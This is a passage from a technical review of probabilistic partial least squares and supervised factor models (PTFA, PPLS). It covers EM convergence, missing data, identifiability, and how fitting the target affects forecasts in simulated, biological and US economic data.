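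Their theorem requires fewer factors than indicators and fewer factors than targets. With a single target, the most common case in forecasting, this allows no factors, so the model does not cover it. With three targets, the model allows at most two factors, while PTFA has no such limit.

The EM algorithm is similar, but its E-step has to estimate both sets of factors and the products between them, and its M-step must keep the loading vectors orthogonal and of length 1. To do this, the M-step computes A = XᵀM, where M now holds the estimates of t, and multiplies A by an inverse matrix square root of AᵀA. El Bouhaddani and colleagues say that different square roots lead to the same optimum. With more than one factor, though, only the symmetric square root maximizes the expected likelihood at that step, so other choices do not guarantee that the likelihood never falls.

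Earlier versions by Gustafsson (2001), Li and colleagues (2011) and Zheng and colleagues (2016) are closer to PTFA because the factors behind the indicators enter the equation for the targets directly. El Bouhaddani and colleagues point out that the parameters of the 2011 and 2016 models are not identifiable, so different parameter values can give the same distribution of the data. This makes the parameters harder to interpret but matters much less for forecasts.

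The model can also give each variable its own noise variance. That seems more realistic for benchmarks, since a test with 50 questions gives noisier scores than one with 5,000. Arai (2025), in *Identifiability and improper solutions in the probabilistic partial least squares regression*, treats this version as a special case of factor analysis and shows that it shares two of its problems, lack of identifiability and improper solutions. In an improper solution, the estimated noise variance of some variable reaches zero or becomes negative, and a factor can then copy one column. Isotropic noise makes this less likely by estimating a single variance for all the indicators, but it treats precise and imprecise benchmarks as equally noisy.

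### Missing scores

A likelihood can use whatever scores a row has. For row i, the sums in the E-step run only over the indicators with recorded scores. If pⱼ is the list of loadings of indicator j, then

Ωᵢ = (I + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ/σx² + QᵀQ/σy²)⁻¹,

mᵢ = Ωᵢ (Σⱼ pⱼxᵢⱼ/σx² + Qᵀyᵢ/σy²).

Each row now has its own uncertainty. In the M-step, the update for indicator j uses only the rows that have a score for it:

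pⱼ = [Σᵢ (Ωᵢ + mᵢmᵢᵀ)]⁻¹ Σᵢ mᵢxᵢⱼ.

The new σx² is the average, over recorded scores, of (xᵢⱼ − pⱼᵀmᵢ)² + pⱼᵀΩᵢpⱼ. All this takes little computation, because Ωᵢ is only a k × k matrix. Bańbura and Modugno published an EM algorithm of this general kind for time series in 2014. It allows arbitrary patterns of missing data and is available in the R package *Dynamic Factor Models*.

When a row has no outcome, the terms in Q and y drop out, but the row still helps to estimate P. This could be useful for AI evaluation, where many models have benchmark scores and few have measured outcomes. Ordinary PLS cannot use rows without outcomes to compute its covariances with the target.

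Exact treatment also gives wider intervals to rows with fewer scores. In the small case the forecasts are as follows.

| Scores available | Forecast | Forecast variance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.341 (x₉ + x₁₀) | 0.618 |
| Only x₉ | 0.560 x₉ | 0.686 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.000 |

As a shortcut for missing data, PTFA's published algorithm first fills each gap with zero, the mean of a standardized column. After each E-step, it replaces the filled value with the fitted value mᵢᵀpⱼ, then runs the M-step as if the table were complete.

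With the parameters held fixed, repeatedly filling in a missing score gives the correct factor estimate but the wrong variance. Suppose x₉ = 1, x₁₀ is missing and the row has no outcome. Setting x₁₀ to zero gives a first factor estimate of 0.49. Filling in 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.39 for x₁₀ raises the estimate to 0.68, the next round raises it to 0.75, and further rounds converge to the exact answer, 0.80. The shortcut still uses 0.22, the variance for a row with two scores, but the correct variance given one score is 0.36.

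The noise variance suffers more. A real score would differ from its fitted value because of noise, but a filled score lies exactly on it. Let φ be the share of cells with recorded scores and r the average squared residual in those cells, and suppose that each row has enough scores to pin down its factors. An exact EM step that treats the missing scores as hidden variables gives each gap its expected noise, so its update is approximately

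σx² ← φ r + (1 − φ) σx²,

which settles at σx² = r. The shortcut leaves out the second term and settles near φr. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table of benchmark scores, φ is 0.233, so the shortcut would report less than a quarter of the true noise variance.

If σx² is too small, the model gives too much weight to each score, relative to the target during fitting and relative to the zero mean of the factors when forecasting. Missing outcomes likewise make σy² too small, and σy² is usually the largest part of the forecast variance. If only 20 of 84 models had outcomes, the shortcut would put σy² at about a quarter of its true value or lower, and the forecast intervals would be far too narrow. A forecaster should therefore use the exact updates when many values are missing.

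It is safer to standardize the columns, using only the recorded scores, before filling the gaps with zero. Herculano and Montoya-Blandón justify filling with zero on the grounds that standardized columns have mean zero, but their pseudocode fills the gaps before standardizing. For raw benchmark scores, this would record a missing result as a failure on every task in that benchmark.

Even the exact updates assume that scores are missing at random, meaning that, given the recorded data, the chance that a score is missing does not depend on its value. This assumption fails when a developer publishes only favorable results.

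### When EM is slow

EM can converge very slowly when the noise is low. Suppose the current loadings are half their true size and the indicators are almost noiseless. The E-step then produces factor estimates about twice as large as they should be, and regressing the indicators on these estimates gives loadings of half the true size again. Only the assumption that the factors have variance 1 corrects the size of the loadings, and its effect is weak when the indicators are precise.

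Suppose the model has one factor, a known noise variance and no target. Near the solution, each iteration of expectation-maximization then removes a fraction 2c/(1 + c)² of the remaining error in the size of the loadings, where c = PᵀP/σx².

| Indicators | c | Error removed per iteration | Iterations to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, with noise variance 0.36 | 3.6 | 34% | 5–6 |
| 2, with noise variance 0.01 | 198 | 1.0% | about 230 |
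| 100, with noise variance 0.36 | 178 | 1.1% | about 210 |

So EM can converge as slowly on a large table of ordinary indicators as on a small table of nearly perfect ones. The usual stopping rule makes this worse, because PTFA stops when the parameters change by less than a tolerance between iterations. If each iteration removes 1% of the error, a tolerance of 0.001 can stop the algorithm while the error is still about 0.1.

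In *On the slow convergence of EM and VBEM in low-noise linear models*, Petersen, Winther and Hansen analyze the problem for a general class of models that includes factor analysis and probabilistic PCA. In the one-factor case above, the error in the size of the loadings has almost no effect on the forecasts, because the factor estimates are too large by the same proportion as the loadings are too small. In models with factors that persist over time, slow convergence can seriously distort the estimates. In *Slow Expectation–Maximization Convergence in Low-Noise Dynamic Factor Models*, Opschoor and van Dijk (2025) find that EM stagnates and gives inaccurate loadings and factors. A faster, adaptive version of EM reduced the root mean squared error of their estimates of current euro area GDP growth by up to 34%.

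Another remedy is to start with EM and switch to a gradient method near the optimum, as Fiorentini, Galesi and Sentana recommend in *A Spectral EM Algorithm for Dynamic Factor Models*. At the very least, a forecaster can tighten the tolerance, start from several points and check that the likelihood has stopped rising.

High noise causes a different problem. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Exact Stiefel Optimization for Probabilistic PLS*, use el Bouhaddani and colleagues' model and argue that joint updates then become sensitive to the starting values, because the loadings and the noise estimate each depend on the other's current value. They avoid this by estimating the noise first and keeping it fixed. With r factors, their estimate of σx² is the average of the p − r smallest eigenvalues of the indicators' covariance matrix. In the ten-indicator example, these are the eight eigenvalues of 0.36, so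 the estimate equals the true noise variance. Averaging all ten eigenvalues would give 1, and more rows would not remove that bias.

Hu and Wang then maximize the likelihood over matrices with orthonormal columns, a set called the Stiefel manifold. After each gradient step, they use a QR factorization to make the columns of the loadings orthonormal again, so every iterate satisfies the constraint exactly. Given the loadings, the likelihood splits into one term per factor. The best variance for each factor then has a closed form, and the best entry of B is the positive root of a cubic equation. The search can still end at a local optimum, so they run it from eight starting points.

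It cannot replace PTFA on evaluation data without changes. It still requires fewer factors than targets, and it takes its eigenvalues from a covariance matrix that cannot be computed directly from an incomplete table. Its error bound for the noise estimate assumes more rows than indicators, and the synthetic tests use 2,000 rows.

### Better prediction intervals

Hu and Wang also correct the width of the intervals. They forecast held-out rows and compute κ, the average squared error relative to the model's predicted variance. They then multiply the forecast variance for new rows by κ. For example, a κ of 1.44 means that the errors are 20% larger than expected. The correction accounts for uncertain parameters, wrong noise assumptions and anything else that makes the errors too large on average.

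They report coverage close to the nominal level in simulations and on two biological datasets. According to the abstract, this requires no recalibration after fitting, but the intervals defined in the paper include κ.

With few rows, κ is very uncertain. For one target and 17 held-out rows, about a fifth of 84, its standard error is √(2/17) = 0.34 even if the model is exactly right. κ is also a single number, so it cannot widen the intervals specifically for rows with few or unusual scores.

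A Bayesian model deals with uncertain parameters more directly. It starts from a prior distribution for the loadings and noise variances and uses the data to update it. The forecast then averages over all plausible parameter values, and its variance has two parts:

average of (Q Ωₓ Qᵀ + σy² I) + covariance of Q mₓ across the parameter values.

The second part is what PTFA's interval leaves out. It is large when the data allow very different loadings.

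*Predicting milk traits from spectral data using Bayesian probabilistic partial least squares* (Urbas, Lovera and colleagues, 2024) presents such a model for the dairy industry, which routinely uses PLS to predict properties of milk from its light spectrum. Urbas, Lovera and colleagues note that PLS users rarely quantify the uncertainty in the parameters, and that choosing the number of factors can be subjective and sensitive to dataset size. Their Bayesian version provides calibrated prediction intervals, so 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time.

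A table of a few dozen AI models would be a harder test because, with so few rows, the prior strongly influences the width of the intervals and there are few held-out outcomes to check them against. A way to see the uncertainty in the parameters that requires less computation is to refit PTFA many times on rows drawn at random with replacement and look at how much the forecasts vary.

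## When the likelihood follows the target and when it ignores it

Maximizing the joint likelihood does not guarantee that the factors will predict the target. The likelihood covers all p + q columns of the table, and a factor can raise it by accounting for variation in any of them. With 133 benchmarks and one outcome, a nuisance factor that affects many benchmarks can raise the likelihood far more than the factor behind the outcome.

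The log-likelihood of a row splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x).

Only the second part measures how well the model forecasts. The first measures how well it describes the p indicators, and it usually dominates when q is small. In *Bayesian exponential family projections for coupled data sources*, Klami, Virtanen and Kaski (2012) call the supervision in such models "weak" because the model treats targets and indicators alike.

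### One factor in the ten-indicator example

Suppose PTFA has one factor and unlimited rows from the ten-indicator example. The eight indicators of A are uncorrelated with everything else, so the best single factor is either A or B. If the factor matches a principal component with eigenvalue λ, the best estimate of σx² is the average of the other nine eigenvalues, (10 − λ)/9. Compared with a model without factors, the indicators then add

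−½ [ln λ + 9 ln((10 − λ)/9)]

to the average log-likelihood per row. The target adds −½ ln(1 − R²), where R² is the R-squared of the forecasts.

| Factors in the model | Gain from indicators | Gain from target | Total gain per row | R-squared of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| A and B | 2.99 | 0.24 | 3.23 | 0.38 |

With one factor, A has the higher log-likelihood, by 1.92 per row. In the fitted model, the target has a loading of zero and a noise variance of 1, so the forecast is the mean for every row. PPLS therefore has an R-squared of 0, compared with 0.38 for PLS with one component. More data makes this worse, because the gap between the two total log-likelihoods grows in proportion to the number of rows.

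A more precise target would not change the result. Even if the target equalled B exactly, the two B indicators could predict it with an R-squared of only 0.78, which would add at most 0.76 to the log-likelihood.

The solution with factor B is still a local maximum, so EM can stop there if it starts close enough. A forecaster who runs EM from several starting points and keeps the solution with the highest likelihood, which is normally good practice, would throw away the one that forecasts well.

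Palmer and Dunson (2025), in *Targeted empirical Bayes for more supervised joint factor analysis*, give a similar example with nine indicators, one target and two factors. The first factor has loadings of up to 8 in absolute value on the indicators and a loading of 0 on the target. The second has loadings of 1 or −1 on four indicators and 1 on the target. In the closest one-factor model, the target's loading is 0.0004 and its estimated noise variance is 1.2, equal to its total variance. They note that the same thing can happen when the likelihood is used to choose the number of factors, because a factor that matters only for the target may not seem worth keeping.

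### How many targets would reverse the choice

Suppose we add more targets, each also equal to 0.7 times B plus its own independent noise with variance 0.51. The total gain from A stays at 2.25 per row, while the gain from B rises to 2.18 with eight targets and 2.47 with nine, so it takes nine targets to reverse the choice. If the model had a single noise variance for all indicators and targets, eight would be enough.

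With nine targets, eleven columns measure B and eight measure A. B needs the extra columns because the targets are noisier than the indicators. So the likelihood follows the targets when there are enough of them to make up a large part of the table. A forecaster with one outcome has too few target columns for this to happen.

### Two factors

With two factors, the model can match the covariance matrix exactly. PPLS then recovers both A and B, and its forecasts have an R-squared of 0.38, the same as PCR with two components.

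In a small sample, the target can still help PPLS find B. How easy a factor is to find depends roughly on the sum of its squared loadings, each divided by the noise variance. For B, this sum is 1.28/0.36 = 3.6 from the indicators alone and 4.5 with the target, so the target adds about half as much information as another B indicator would. If 100 indicators measured B, the target's contribution would be negligible.

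Adding factors is the simplest remedy, but the model has to include every nuisance factor that is more prominent than the relevant one. Each extra factor adds up to p + q loadings to estimate from the same rows. Kelly and Pruitt's filter avoids this because it needs only as many factors as are relevant to the target.

The imbalance makes PPLS less likely than PLS to overfit the target when nothing predicts it, though it can also make PPLS miss a real but minor factor. In a table of pure noise, PLS chooses weights that fit the target by chance, whereas the best PPLS factor is close to the first principal component.

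### Maximal covariance and maximal variance

Etievant and Viallon found a stronger version of the problem in the model of el Bouhaddani and colleagues, which has separate but linked factors for indicators and targets. In the notation of the previous section, the covariance between indicators and targets is

Cov(x, y) = W T B Cᵀ,

where T is the diagonal matrix of the factor variances. W and C have orthonormal columns and TB is diagonal, so this is a singular value decomposition. The columns of W are therefore the weights that PLS-SVD would find, as they should be in a probabilistic version of PLS.

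But the model also implies that

Var(x) = W T Wᵀ + σx² I.

The j-th column of W is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue τⱼ + σx², where τⱼ is the variance of factor j. Any vector orthogonal to all the columns of W is an eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue σx². The columns of W must therefore be the leading principal component directions of the indicators, possibly in a different order. The same argument applies to C and the targets.

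So whenever the model is true, the directions of maximal covariance are also directions of maximal variance. If the factor variances all differ, a researcher could find W from the indicators alone. The constraints also rule out a nuisance factor like A, because every entry of B must be positive, which means every indicator factor affects a target.

PTFA allows nuisance factors but has a similar property. Its covariance matrix for the indicators is PPᵀ + σx²I, so the k columns of P, if linearly independent, span the same space as the first k principal components. If the model is correct and there are unlimited rows, PTFA's forecasts match those of PCR with k components. Any advantage over PCR must come from finite samples or from data that do not fit the model.

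Etievant and Viallon ran two simulations with 20 indicators, 20 targets, three factors and between 50 and 5,000 rows. In the first, the data came from el Bouhaddani and colleagues' model. The model's EM algorithm, PLS-SVD and two separate PCAs performed similarly, and their estimates approached the true weights as the number of rows grew. In the second, the noise was correlated across variables. PLS-SVD still did well, but the EM algorithm did much worse. It was not much better than the PCAs, and its estimates were generally closer to theirs than to PLS-SVD's.

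The noise in the second simulation was chosen so that PCA and PLS-SVD give different answers, so the simulation does not show how often they differ in practice. It does show that fitting a model called PLS may give a result close to PCA. *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares* (2025) supports using covariances directly. It proves that, in a model where each block of variables has both shared and private components, PLS-SVD detects the shared directions in large tables better than separate PCAs do.

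### Does PTFA reproduce PLS?

Herculano and Montoya-Blandón argue in an appendix that the maximum likelihood solution of PTFA reproduces standard PLS. They start from the condition that the derivative of the likelihood is zero, and reduce the case they consider most likely in practice to three equations:

- P = S Cₓ⁻¹ P
- Q = S_yx Cₓ⁻¹ P
- Y = X Cₓ⁻¹ P Qᵀ

Here Cₓ = PPᵀ + σx²I, S is the sample covariance matrix of the indicators, and S_yx contains the sample covariances between the targets and the indicators.

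The third equation requires the forecast to equal the target in every fitted row. Maximum likelihood does not require this, and when there are more rows than indicators, a noisy target normally makes an exact fit impossible.

The three equations also contradict each other. Substituting the third into the second and then using the first gives Q = Q Pᵀ Cₓ⁻¹ P, which is the same as

Q (I + PᵀP/σx²)⁻¹ = 0.

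The matrix in brackets is invertible whenever σx² is positive, so Q must be zero. The third equation then makes every target zero in every row, which is impossible for a standardized target.

The first equation does not involve the targets. It is the condition for probabilistic PCA, and its solutions for P are built from eigenvectors of S. The appendix therefore does not show that PTFA finds the PLS factors, and the ten-indicator example with one factor shows that it does not always do so. PTFA's performance in forecasting experiments has to be judged separately, because those experiments do not rely on this derivation.

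### Private factors

Another remedy is to give the indicators some factors of their own:

x = P f + V g + e,  y = Q f + u.

The factors in g are private to the indicators, so they can absorb nuisance variation while f explains the target. Klami and colleagues use this structure in a version of PLS for exponential-family data, such as yes-or-no answers and counts. PO2PLS, a later model from el Bouhaddani's group, allows private factors in both blocks.

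Klami and colleagues tested the idea on artificial binary data with 20 indicators and one target. One factor was shared and five were private to the indicators. They fitted the models to 50 rows and tested them on 950 in each of 80 datasets. A standard supervised model with one factor failed to find the shared factor and needed six factors for the best accuracy. The model with private factors reached the same accuracy with one shared factor but also needed five private ones. Klami and colleagues concluded that the main benefit of private factors was easier interpretation.

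With one target, this result holds because the k factors of PTFA can always be rotated so that only one of them loads on the target. The rotated model has one shared factor and k − 1 private factors, and it has the same likelihood and forecasts as the original. Private factors therefore do not improve on PTFA with the same total number of factors, unless they come with further restrictions or a different prior. If the model has too few factors in total, it can still use all of them to fit nuisance factors.

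### Unrestricted noise

Etievant and Viallon propose allowing any correlation between the noise in different indicators. The noise can then absorb nuisance factors, and only the covariances between indicators and targets determine W. Their version keeps orthonormal loadings but uses a single set of factors for both blocks.

This removes the bias towards high-variance directions but requires many more parameters. An unrestricted noise covariance matrix for 133 indicators has 8,911 distinct entries, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table has about 2,600 recorded scores. With fewer rows than indicators, the likelihood has no maximum, because the fitted variance in some directions can become arbitrarily small. Even with enough rows, each M-step needs a numerical search over orthonormal matrices, and Etievant and Viallon had not fully worked out the algorithm.

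With one target, unrestricted noise also removes the benefit of having factors, because the model can match any covariance matrix and its forecasts are therefore those of ordinary least squares. In the ten-indicator example with 20 rows, these forecasts are worse than predicting the mean.

### More weight on the target

A forecaster can also keep the same model and give the target more weight. If log p(y | x) counted nine times in the ten-indicator example, B's total would be 0.08 + 9 × 0.24, just enough to beat A.

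Many methods instead put the extra weight on log p(y | f), the fit of the target given the factors. Talbot, Dunson and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Autoencoders Learn Robust Joint Factor Models of Neural Activity*, call the resulting problem factor dragging. The estimated factors depend heavily on the target during fitting, so they change greatly when the target is unknown.

Talbot and colleagues analyze a simplified version of the model in which a weight μ multiplies the squared error for the target. This is equivalent to PCA on the indicators and √μ times the target. In the ten-indicator example, setting μ = 5 switches the single factor from A to B, and the factor has an R-squared of 0.97 for the target in the fitted rows. But the factor consists mostly of the target itself. When only the indicators are available, the forecasts are about twice as large as they should be, and their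 out-of-sample error is 1.13. The direction is right, so regressing the target on the factor estimated from the indicators would restore the R-squared of 0.38.

Talbot and colleagues solve this by computing the factors from the indicators alone, even during fitting, while still using the target to choose how to compute them. In the same example, the factor switches to B once μ exceeds about 10, and the forecasts then have an R-squared of 0.38 without any correction.

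They used brain recordings from 26 mice, fitting the model on 18 and testing it on eight. The task was to tell stressful from non-stressful conditions using five factors. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.77 when they extracted factors without the outcome, 0.78 with ordinary extra weight and 0.93 with their method. But the squared error in reconstructing the recordings rose from 0.21 to 0.28. They chose the weight by a rule of thumb rather than by cross-validation, which may have put the ordinary weighting at a disadvantage.

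Palmer and Dunson emphasize the target differently, by fixing σy² at a value chosen by cross-validation. The smaller σy² is, the more an unexplained target lowers the likelihood, until the likelihood is highest for a factor that explains the target. In their ten-variable example, this switch happens when σy² is about 0.06, although the true value is 0.2. In the ten-indicator example here, it happens at about 0.15, compared with a true value of 0.51.

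They tried this on US health survey data, predicting body mass index from 19 chemical exposures. The next table shows out-of-sample errors averaged over 50 random splits. Always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1.

| Rows used for fitting | σy² chosen by cross-validation | σy² estimated with the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.044 | 1.029 |
| 100 | 1.022 | 1.016 |
| 200 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
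| 400 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| 1,600 | 0.931 | 0.933 |

In a simulation where the target depended only on the weakest of ten factors, the method did slightly worse than the ordinary joint model with 200 or 500 rows and slightly better with 1,000 or more. This is discouraging for tables with fewer than 100 rows, where choosing σy² by cross-validation adds another source of error.

At the extreme, a forecaster can drop log p(x) and maximize log p(y | x) alone. With one target and one factor, the forecast coefficients are proportional to P, which can point in any direction, so this gives ordinary least squares again. The log p(x) term stabilizes the coefficients, so a forecaster needs a weight on it that keeps some of this stability without letting nuisance factors dominate.

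### Identifiability and improper solutions

The rotation that makes private factors redundant also makes PTFA's factors hard to interpret. In the model with both A and B, one fit might return the two original factors and another two mixtures of them. Both fits would forecast equally well, but only the first would show that A is irrelevant.

Arai proves that a model with shared and private factors is identifiable under certain constraints. The number of shared factors cannot exceed the number of targets, so with one target there can be only one shared factor. The targets' loadings on different shared factors must be orthogonal, and so must the indicators' loadings on different private factors. Further conditions fix the order and signs of the factors.

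Arai's model starts with a separate noise variance for each indicator and target, which can lead to improper solutions. If we use only x₉, x₁₀ and the target from the ten-indicator example, with one factor and loadings a, b and c, the correlations are ab = 0.64, ac = 0.56 and bc = 0.56. Then a² = 0.64 × 0.56 / 0.56 = 0.64, and the noise variance of x₉ is 1 − a² = 0.36.

In a sample of 20 rows, the correlations could easily be 0.64, 0.70 and 0.42. The last two differ from their true values by 0.14, about one standard error. The formula then gives a² = 0.64 × 0.70 / 0.42 = 1.07 and a noise variance of −0.07. The maximum likelihood estimate of that variance is zero, which makes the factor an exact copy of x₉, so the forecast gives x₁₀ no weight. Arai notes that improper solutions do not necessarily harm prediction, but they can slow the numerical search.

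To prevent them, Arai requires the factors to explain the same share of the variance in every column. For standardized columns, this means every indicator and target has the same noise variance. The constraint removes the flexibility that separate variances were meant to provide.

Arai tested the model on 3,264 HIV samples, using seven mutations to predict resistance to three drugs. The next table compares R-squared on the half of the data not used for fitting.

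| Drug | Arai's model | el Bouhaddani and colleagues' model | Ordinary PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indinavir | 0.711 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| Nelfinavir | 0.586 | 0.581 | 0.587 |
| Saquinavir | 0.618 | 0.583 | 0.619 |

Arai's model had three shared and five private factors, while the other two had three factors or components. Arai's model forecast about as well as PLS. The lower result for saquinavir suggests that el Bouhaddani and colleagues' stricter constraints can reduce accuracy, as Arai argues. The data had thousands of rows, only seven indicators and three related targets, which made this a much easier setting than a wide table with one outcome.

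## What using the target has gained in forecasting experiments

Herculano and Montoya-Blandón compared PTFA with PLS, PCR and a probabilistic version of PCA, first on simulated data and then on economic data. Each simulated table had 200 rows, 10 indicators, 3 targets and 2 factors. The loadings were random numbers between 0 and 1, and in the basic version the noise in every column had variance 1.

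In one such table, PTFA had an average R-squared of 68.1% across the three targets, compared with 56.5% for PLS. PTFA also did better when the noise was correlated between columns, and when it was heavy-tailed in the indicators and skewed in the targets. Over 1,000 tables of the basic kind, the whole distribution of R-squared was higher for PTFA than for PLS, and higher for PLS than for the two kinds of PCA.

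### Do the fitted values use the target?

All of these figures measure fit on the same rows used to estimate the models. That matters more for PTFA than for PLS, because PTFA's factor estimates during fitting contain the outcomes themselves. The paper does not say whether its R-squared comes from these estimates or from forecasts that use the indicators alone.

The software suggests that the in-sample factors are extracted using the targets as well as the features. In an early release by Herculano and Montoya-Blandón, the in-sample function, `fitted(X, Y)`, took the targets as an input. In the current release, `fitted()` takes no data in the basic example, and the PyPI documentation says the stored factors are extracted from both features and targets.

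The size of the gain also indicates that PTFA's fitted values almost certainly include the target. PTFA's real forecasts are weighted sums of the indicators, and no weighted sum can fit a set of rows better than ordinary least squares fitted to those same rows with all ten indicators. In this design, two PLS components come close to the best possible weights. With 200 rows, least squares would add only two or three percentage points to the R-squared of PLS, but PTFA added 11.6.

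The next table shows how much difference this makes for typical loadings, assuming the model's parameters are exactly right and the indicators have noise variance 1.

| Noise variance of the targets | R-squared of forecasts from indicators | R-squared with both factors known | R-squared of fitted values that use the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
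| 4 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.031 |

In every row, the fitted values appear to do better than someone who knows the factors, which no real forecast could do on average. With a noise variance of 1, they overstate the R-squared of the forecasts by 14 points, which is similar to PTFA's published lead over PLS. (Both published figures are much higher than these settings would usually produce, so that table was an unusually easy one or had less noise than stated.)

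Herculano and Montoya-Blandón also varied the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 5 and found that PTFA's lead was clearest in noisy data, especially with noisy targets. This is weak evidence that PTFA copes better with noise, because the inflation in the table above grows from 38% to 49% of the true R-squared as the targets get noisier, even though it shrinks in percentage points. Estimating the parameters adds to the inflation. When indicators and targets both have a standard deviation of 5, the data are close to pure noise. Two factors fitted to 13 columns of pure noise with 200 rows would give fitted values an R-squared of roughly 13%, compared with about 5% for least squares, although there would be nothing to forecast.

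### PTFA's economic forecasts

The out-of-sample tests don't have this problem. In the main test, Herculano and Montoya-Blandón used 126 monthly US economic series from July 1961 to March 2023. They fitted each model to a rolling window of 180 months and forecast one target at a time, using seven factors for every method. The table gives the mean squared forecast errors.

| Target | Months ahead | PLS | PCR | PTFA | PTFA with persistent factors |
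|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.8536 | 0.7397 | 0.7228 | 0.7172 |
| | 6 | 1.3816 | 0.9172 | 0.9106 | 0.9090 |
| | 12 | 1.4917 | 0.9459 | 0.9296 | 0.9177 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1 | 1.1560 | 1.0503 | 1.0380 | 1.0373 |
| | 6 | 1.8003 | 1.0271 | 1.0173 | 1.0162 |
| | 12 | 1.8119 | 1.0225 | 1.0095 | 1.0159 |
| Unemployment rate | 1 | 1.0654 | 0.9227 | 0.9182 | 0.9094 |
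| | 6 | 1.3985 | 1.0638 | 1.0392 | 1.0342 |
| | 12 | 1.6456 | 1.0448 | 1.0215 | 1.0132 |

PTFA beat PLS by 10% to 44%, but it beat PCR by only 0.5% to 2.3%. For industrial production one month ahead, the error was 0.131 lower with PTFA than with PLS, and 0.114 lower with PCR than with PLS. PCR therefore achieved 87% of PTFA's gain over PLS here without using the target to build the factors.

PTFA forecast only slightly better than PCR, which makes sense because one target alongside 126 indicators has little influence on the likelihood. It had the advantage in all nine comparisons, but these share the same indicators and cover overlapping periods, and there are no significance tests.

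The comparison also puts PLS at a disadvantage because it uses seven factors, a number chosen to describe the 126 series, and unnecessary components harm PLS more than PCR. A fairer test would choose the number separately for each method. Groen and Kapetanios found that PLS usually forecast better than PCR and ridge regression on monthly US data, so PTFA's results do not show that PLS is generally worse for this kind of problem.

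It's also unclear how useful some of these forecasts are. The targets were standardized, so always guessing the mean should give an error of about 1, and PTFA's error is above 1 in five of the nine cases. The results don't include this benchmark or a more demanding one, a forecast from the target's own past values.

The last column of the table comes from a version of PTFA in which each month's factors depend on the previous month's. This version had the lowest error in seven of the nine cases. But it gains from persistence as well as from the target, and the comparison included no unsupervised model with persistent factors. Another version, which lets the noise variances change over time, had a higher error than basic PTFA in every case except inflation one month ahead.

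### Predicting the equity premium

The second test was to predict the US equity premium (the return on stocks minus the return on a safe asset) one month ahead, using 26 monthly signals and a rolling window of 120 months.

| Factors | PLS | PCR | PTFA | PTFA with persistent factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7941 | 0.7528 | 0.7329 | 0.7319 |
| 2 | 0.8624 | 0.7492 | 0.7508 | 0.7425 |
| 3 | 0.9253 | 0.7553 | 0.7476 | 0.7411 |

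With one factor, PTFA's error was 2.6% lower than PCR's. With two factors, PCR was slightly better, and with three, PTFA was 1% better. PLS got steadily worse with more components, as one would expect from overfitting, but it was also less accurate than the other two methods with only one.

An error of 0.73 would normally mean an R-squared of 27%, which would be extraordinary for monthly stock returns. A more likely explanation is that the returns were standardized over the whole sample. The sample starts in 1926, so the forecasts begin about ten years later and miss some of the most volatile months in the data. Forecasting the mean might therefore also give an error well below 1. The differences between methods are still informative, but the errors don't measure how predictable the premium is.

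Herculano and Montoya-Blandón also used PTFA to build indices of financial conditions from 16 financial variables. Interest rate spreads and debt had more weight when the target was inflation, while stock returns and market volatility had more weight when it was GDP growth or unemployment. The indices for GDP growth and unemployment were the most similar to the one from PCA. This shows that the target can influence PTFA's factors when there are few indicators, but they did not test here whether the indices forecast better.

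### Screening and scaling the indicators

Other methods use the target to prepare the indicators and then run ordinary PCA on them. The simplest is screening, which Bair and colleagues introduced for cancer diagnosis in 2006 and Bai and Ng brought to economic forecasting in 2008. The forecaster measures how strongly each indicator is related to the target, drops the weakest ones, and extracts principal components from the rest. Bai and Ng considered hard thresholds, which test each indicator separately, and soft thresholds, which use a penalized regression to set some coefficients to zero.

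In the ten-indicator example with population covariances, screening drops the eight indicators of the nuisance factor A. The first principal component of the remaining two indicators measures B, so PCR needs only one component to reach an R-squared of 0.38.

Scaled PCA, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps all the indicators. It regresses the target on each standardized indicator separately, multiplies each indicator by its slope, and then applies PCA. In the example, the slopes are 0 for the A indicators and 0.56 for the B indicators, so scaled PCA gives the same result as screening.

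The two methods would not help in the variant where the target depends equally on A and B. All ten slopes are then 0.4, so scaling changes nothing and there is no reason to drop any indicator. The first component still measures A alone, so a forecaster would have to keep the second component, as in ordinary PCR.

Scaling also has a problem when many indicators are irrelevant. Hounyo and Li (2026) point out in *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* that sampling error gives every irrelevant indicator a small nonzero slope, of the order of 1/√n. If only a small share of the indicators matter, the noise from the others can add up until the forecasts no longer approach the best possible ones. Chun and Keleş found much the same problem for PLS.

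### Finding weak factors one at a time

A weak factor moves only a few indicators, or moves them only slightly. Screening once may not find it if the target also depends on a strong factor, because the indicators of the strong factor can take up most of the places. Giglio, Xiu and Zhang's solution is to repeat the selection:

1. Select a fixed number of indicators with the largest absolute covariances with the target.
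2. Take the first principal component of these indicators as a factor.
3. Regress the target and all the indicators on this factor, and replace them with their residuals.
4. Repeat until no remaining indicator has a large enough covariance with the target.

The third step is like deflation in PLS. Removing the strong factor makes the weak factor's indicators more likely to rank highest. Unlike PLS, this method uses the target only to select indicators and uses PCA to set their weights. This makes it less likely to fit noise in the target, although it can still select a strong nuisance factor by chance.

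The method relies on a subset of indicators in which all the factors are strong. This subset can be a shrinking share of the table as the table grows, but the number of indicators in it has to keep increasing, because the accuracy of the estimated factor depends on how many relevant indicators are averaged. With only two indicators of B, even perfect selection would give an R-squared of 0.38, compared with 0.49 for B itself. None of these methods can reliably recover a factor so weak that its eigenvalue is no larger than those of the noise.

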